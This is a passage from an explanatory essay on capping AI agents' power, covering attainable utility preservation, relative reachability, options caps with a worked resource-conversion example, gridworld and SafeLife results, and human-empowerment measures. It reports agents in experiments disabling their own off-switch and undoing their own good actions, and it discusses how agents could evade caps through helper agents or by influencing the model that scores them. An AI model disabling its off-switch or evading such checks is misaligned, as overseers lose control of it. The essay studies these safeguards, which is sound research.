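The agent receives its reward for the main task minus λ × Penalty/Scale, where Scale is the sum of the values Qᵢ(s, ∅) and λ sets how strict the penalty is. The penalty applies to gains in ability as well as losses.

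Relative reachability, from Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, does without auxiliary goals. Let reach(x, y) be 1 if the agent is already in state y, and let it shrink with each step the agent needs to get there from x. The penalty for being in state s instead of a baseline state s′ is

the average over all states y of max(reach(s′, y) − reach(s, y), 0)

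This version counts only losses, because it is meant to prevent damage. An agent that accumulates resources without closing off any options receives no penalty. To limit accumulation, an overseer would have to swap the two terms.

### From a penalty to a hard cap

A penalty works like a price, so an agent will pay it if the reward for the main task is large enough. A hard cap would instead forbid any action that takes the agent past a limit. Let V_g(s) be the best result the agent could get on a feared outcome g, such as the size of the largest model it could train, and let c_g be the limit. The cap is

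V_g(s) ≤ c_g for every feared outcome g

The overseer has to calculate V_g as if the agent ignored the cap. If the overseer assumed the agent would obey, it would judge every position safe, because an agent that obeys the cap can't exceed it.

Conversion can't raise V_g if the overseer scores outcomes at a fixed date, because any plan available to the agent after a conversion was already available before it, as "convert first, then follow the plan". V_g is therefore a monotone in the sense used in resource theories, though usually not an additive one. An agent that starts under the limit can't exceed it by converting resources, but it can still exceed it through luck, a gift or a discovery that the calculation left out.

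Planning under such a cap is a standard problem. Dolgov and Durfee describe models in which each action has a cost as well as a reward, and the agent maximises its expected reward while keeping its expected cost within a bound. If an action has a cost of 1 when it leads past the limit and 0 otherwise, a bound of zero gives a hard cap. Linear programming solves such problems in polynomial time, but a realistic agent has an enormous number of possible states.

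### 100 units of money under each cap

This example uses the invented rates from the discussion of joint caps. One unit of money buys 0.4 compute, one unit of compute sells for 2 money or makes 1.5 influence, and one unit of influence raises 0.8 money. The overseer fears a training run that needs 30 compute at once and a campaign that needs 45 influence. A holdings cap allows the agent at most 20 compute at any moment. An options cap requires that the agent be unable to reach either 30 compute or 45 influence.

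| The agent holds | Most compute it could reach | Most influence it could reach | Holdings cap | Options cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 money | 40 | 60 | Allows | Forbids |
| 70 money | 28 | 42 | Allows | Allows |
| 28 compute | 28 | 42 | Forbids | Allows |
| 42 influence | 13.4 | 42 | Allows | Allows |
| 50 influence | 16 | 50 | Allows | Forbids |

The holdings cap stops an agent with 100 money from doing the training run but not from running the campaign, because the agent can buy 20 compute, turn it into 30 influence, and repeat this to reach 60 influence. The holdings cap also forbids an agent from holding 28 compute but allows another to hold 70 money, although both can reach exactly the same outcomes. The options cap treats these two agents alike.

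With constant rates, the options cap is equivalent to two of the weighted totals from the discussion of exact caps, with limits of 30 compute and 45 influence. The two approaches differ when rates depend on the amount traded. Suppose a provider starts selling lots of 30 compute for 63 money. An agent with 40 money and 12 compute can sell its compute for 24 money, which gives it 64, and buy a lot. An agent with 20 money and 21 compute can raise only 62 money, so it can't buy one. Any single weighted total strict enough to forbid 63 money alone and 30 compute alone forbids both agents' holdings, while the options cap forbids only the first agent's.

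### What the experiments measured

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli tested AUP in five gridworlds, simple simulated worlds laid out like a board game. In each, the agent had a tempting way to do harm, such as irreversibly pushing a crate into a corner or disabling its own off-switch. The full AUP agent planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model of the world and got the best possible outcome in all five. An agent with no penalty did so in two, and an agent penalised by relative reachability did so in three. The auxiliary goals were random, and five were enough in the crate world.

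The off-switch world is the most relevant to a cap, because an agent that disables its switch gains options. A version of AUP that penalised only losses disabled the switch, and a version that learned by trial and error and compared each action with doing nothing for one step did too. In a simplified case, that comparison gives a penalty of 1 for disabling the switch, whereas comparing with actual shutdown would give 1/(1 − γ), or 250 at the value of γ in the experiments. An overseer who compared accumulating money with waiting one step could underestimate the agent's gain in the same way, because an agent that waits can still earn the money later.

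*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) then tested AUP in SafeLife, a game with billions of states in which patterns of living cells grow and die. The agent earned rewards for building or removing certain patterns, and the paper measured how much it disturbed green cells, which did not affect its reward. AUP used a single auxiliary goal, which a small neural network derived from random exploration. The paper compared AUP with PPO, a standard learning algorithm without a penalty.

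| Task | Side effects compared with PPO | Reward compared with PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Building patterns, few green cells | 28% | Higher |
| Removing red cells | About 75% | About the same |
| Building patterns, more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Building patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% | 11% higher |

These are good results for such a crude auxiliary goal. An agent with a simpler penalty on any change to the starting state disturbed fewer green cells in the second and third tasks, but it earned less reward, and in the fourth it usually earned none. When the researchers raised λ, which sets the strength of the penalty, far enough, the AUP agent stopped moving.

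Only the off-switch world tested whether agents avoid gaining power; the other experiments tested whether they avoid damage. Nothing in these worlds is for sale, so they provide no direct evidence about converting one resource into another. Turner wrote in his 2022 dissertation that he had no reliable way to prevent AI agents from seeking power.

### Which goals to count

A measure of an agent's options depends on the goals used to compute it. Turner et al. point out that if the distribution of goals contains only the goal of being in a dead-end state, that state has the highest POWER. Even with a neutral distribution, POWER can be a poor guide to how many options an agent has. If each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, an agent that can choose freely among n states has a POWER of n/(n + 1). That is 0.91 for ten states and 0.99 for a hundred, so a tenfold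 increase in options would barely count against a cap on POWER.

The usual reply is that abilities are correlated. A broken machine hinders most goals that involve a factory, and more money helps with most goals that involve buying things, so a few random goals may represent the rest. The gridworld results support this for damage, but the reply is less convincing for specialised knowledge. Few random goals depend on a particular bank account number, so the score would barely change when an agent learned it.

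An overseer could instead list the outcomes it fears, as in the example with 30 compute and 45 influence. It would then have to foresee them, and combining them into one score would again require weights. Krakovna and colleagues suggest weighting states by how much people care about reaching them. This seems a better use of weights than comparing resources, since an overseer probably knows more about which outcomes it fears than about the rate at which other resources convert into influence. But the score still wouldn't be objective. Sienicki and Sienicki note that there is no agreed single scale for measuring either the capability of AI systems or people's capacity to control them.

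### The baseline and the horizon

A penalty on changes also needs a baseline to measure them from. Krakovna and colleagues compared three baselines in gridworlds. When they used the starting state, the agent took a dish of sushi off a conveyor belt to stop a person from eating it, because that would have been an irreversible change. When they used the state the world would have reached if the agent had never acted, the agent rescued a vase from the belt, collected its reward and put the vase back to be broken. Comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment avoided both problems.

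That third baseline also has faults. If an agent driving a car on a winding road did nothing, the car would crash and any coffee in it would spill, so the agent would get no penalty for spilling the coffee while driving. If the baseline were used to limit accumulation, it would also let small gains compound. An agent allowed to raise its abilities by 1% over doing nothing at each step could increase them 2.7-fold in 100 steps.

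A hard cap on V_g needs no baseline, because it limits the level of ability rather than the change in it, but it does require a horizon, meaning the number of rounds ahead the overseer looks. In the earlier growth loop, an agent could multiply its money by 1.2 each round. An overseer who looks ten rounds ahead should therefore treat 100 units of money as about 619, and one who looks a single round ahead should treat them as 120. The ten-round horizon would forbid almost any agent that can reinvest its earnings, while the one-round horizon would allow the agent to grow for a while but give the overseer only one round's warning.

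### Options that pass to helpers

An agent can lower its own score by giving resources away. In the example, an agent with 100 money could give 60 to a second agent that shares its goal. The first could then reach only 16 compute and the second only 24, both under the limit of 30, but by pooling their money they could still reach 40. If the second agent takes orders from the first, a good model includes its resources among the first agent's options. But if the second agent pursues the shared goal independently, the first agent's score can stay low while the second advances the goal.

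*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) addresses part of this problem. It describes an agent with five objectives, in order of priority: deferring to people, keeping its off-switch working, telling the truth, having little impact and doing its task. The impact objective uses a form of AUP and has enough weight to outrank the task. If the task reward lies between −1 and 1, and an impact penalty of 0.1 has to outweigh any possible gain on the task, the impact objective needs more than 20 times the task's weight. The paper also requires any agents that the first one creates to accept shutdown. An overseer could then stop those agents, but only after noticing them, and the requirement doesn't limit what they hold.

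Another approach is to measure what people can still do. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, object that AUP and relative reachability take the agent's side of the interaction, and propose a measure of human power inspired by Sen. Let C_g be the probability that a person attains goal g, discounted for delay. The person's power in bits is

I = log₂ Σ C_g^ζ

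where ζ is greater than 1, and Heitzig and Potham suggest 2. Someone who can choose between two certain outcomes has 1 bit. Someone who can choose between two coin tosses, with four different outcomes in all, has none, because 4 × (1/2)² = 1. The formula therefore rewards reliable options.

They combine individuals' scores so that a loss for someone with few options counts heavily. The total for a population is

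P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI)

With ξ set to 1, two people with 3 bits each give a total of 2. If one has 5 bits and the other has 1, the total falls to about 0.9, although they still have 6 bits between them.

This measure accounts for helpers better, because people's options shrink when machines crowd them out, whichever machine holds the resources. An overseer could turn it into a floor by forbidding actions that would push P below some level. Heitzig and Potham instead have the AI system raise human power, which does not directly limit the system's own power. Their formula also takes the system's future behaviour as given, so a person who can get anything as long as the system keeps helping would score high, even if the system could withdraw its help at any time.

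An earlier version, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025), partly addresses this by having the system assume that people plan for the worst action it hasn't ruled out. This gives the system a reason to make binding commitments. The methods in both papers require a model of the world and of how people would pursue each possible goal. The 2026 paper is purely theoretical and leaves practical estimation and testing to a companion paper.

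### Whose model does the measuring

All of these measures depend on a model that can predict what an agent could do. Exact relative reachability compares every pair of states, so a world with a million states requires a trillion comparisons. Better methods can reduce the work. Dolgov and Durfee took minutes to solve problems for which a straightforward method would need to value up to 2¹⁰⁰ sets of resources. But their main algorithm allocates reusable resources once, before any agent acts, so it doesn't cover an agent that keeps buying and selling.

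The AUP experiments relied on the agent's own learning to measure what it could attain. One advantage is that an agent can't deliberately use an option it doesn't know about. But in SafeLife the researchers spent a million steps training the network that estimated the auxiliary values, then froze it while the agent went on learning. A frozen network misses whatever the agent discovers later. If the network instead keeps learning from the agent's experience, the agent gains some control over its own score, and an agent under a penalty benefits when the network underestimates its abilities. Nayebi's impact term has a related weakness, because it uses the agent's beliefs about the world and will miss an effect that the agent doesn't expect.

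An overseer could run a separate model instead, but that model has to be at least as good as the agent at finding plans. Any plan it finds gives only a lower bound on what the agent could do. To be safe, the overseer needs an upper bound, such as one calculated by assuming the agent can convert fractions of a resource. Such bounds still cover only the conversions included in the model.

### Where the exchange rates go

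An options cap therefore still needs exchange rates, but they are now part of the model, where a missing conversion does the same damage as in a joint cap. If the model left out supporters' donations of processor time, at the rate of 0.7 compute per unit of influence considered earlier, it would rate an agent with 42 influence as safe, even though those donations create a growth loop that would take the agent past 30 compute.

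The overseer doesn't have to express each conversion rate as one fixed weight. The model can include bulk discounts, reusable tools, and data that becomes harder to replace as it runs short. Someone could plausibly build and check such a model for an agent with a few known tools, but for an agent that can spend freely online, the model would have to cover most of what money and persuasion can do.

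The rates also become harder to inspect, because a learned model doesn't list them. An overseer can recover some of them by using the model to estimate what an agent could attain with 100 units of money and no compute, and then how much compute an agent with no money would need to attain the same outcomes. If the implied price of an hour on an H100 is far from what customers are paying that week, the model has that rate wrong, and probably has errors in other rates that can't be looked up.
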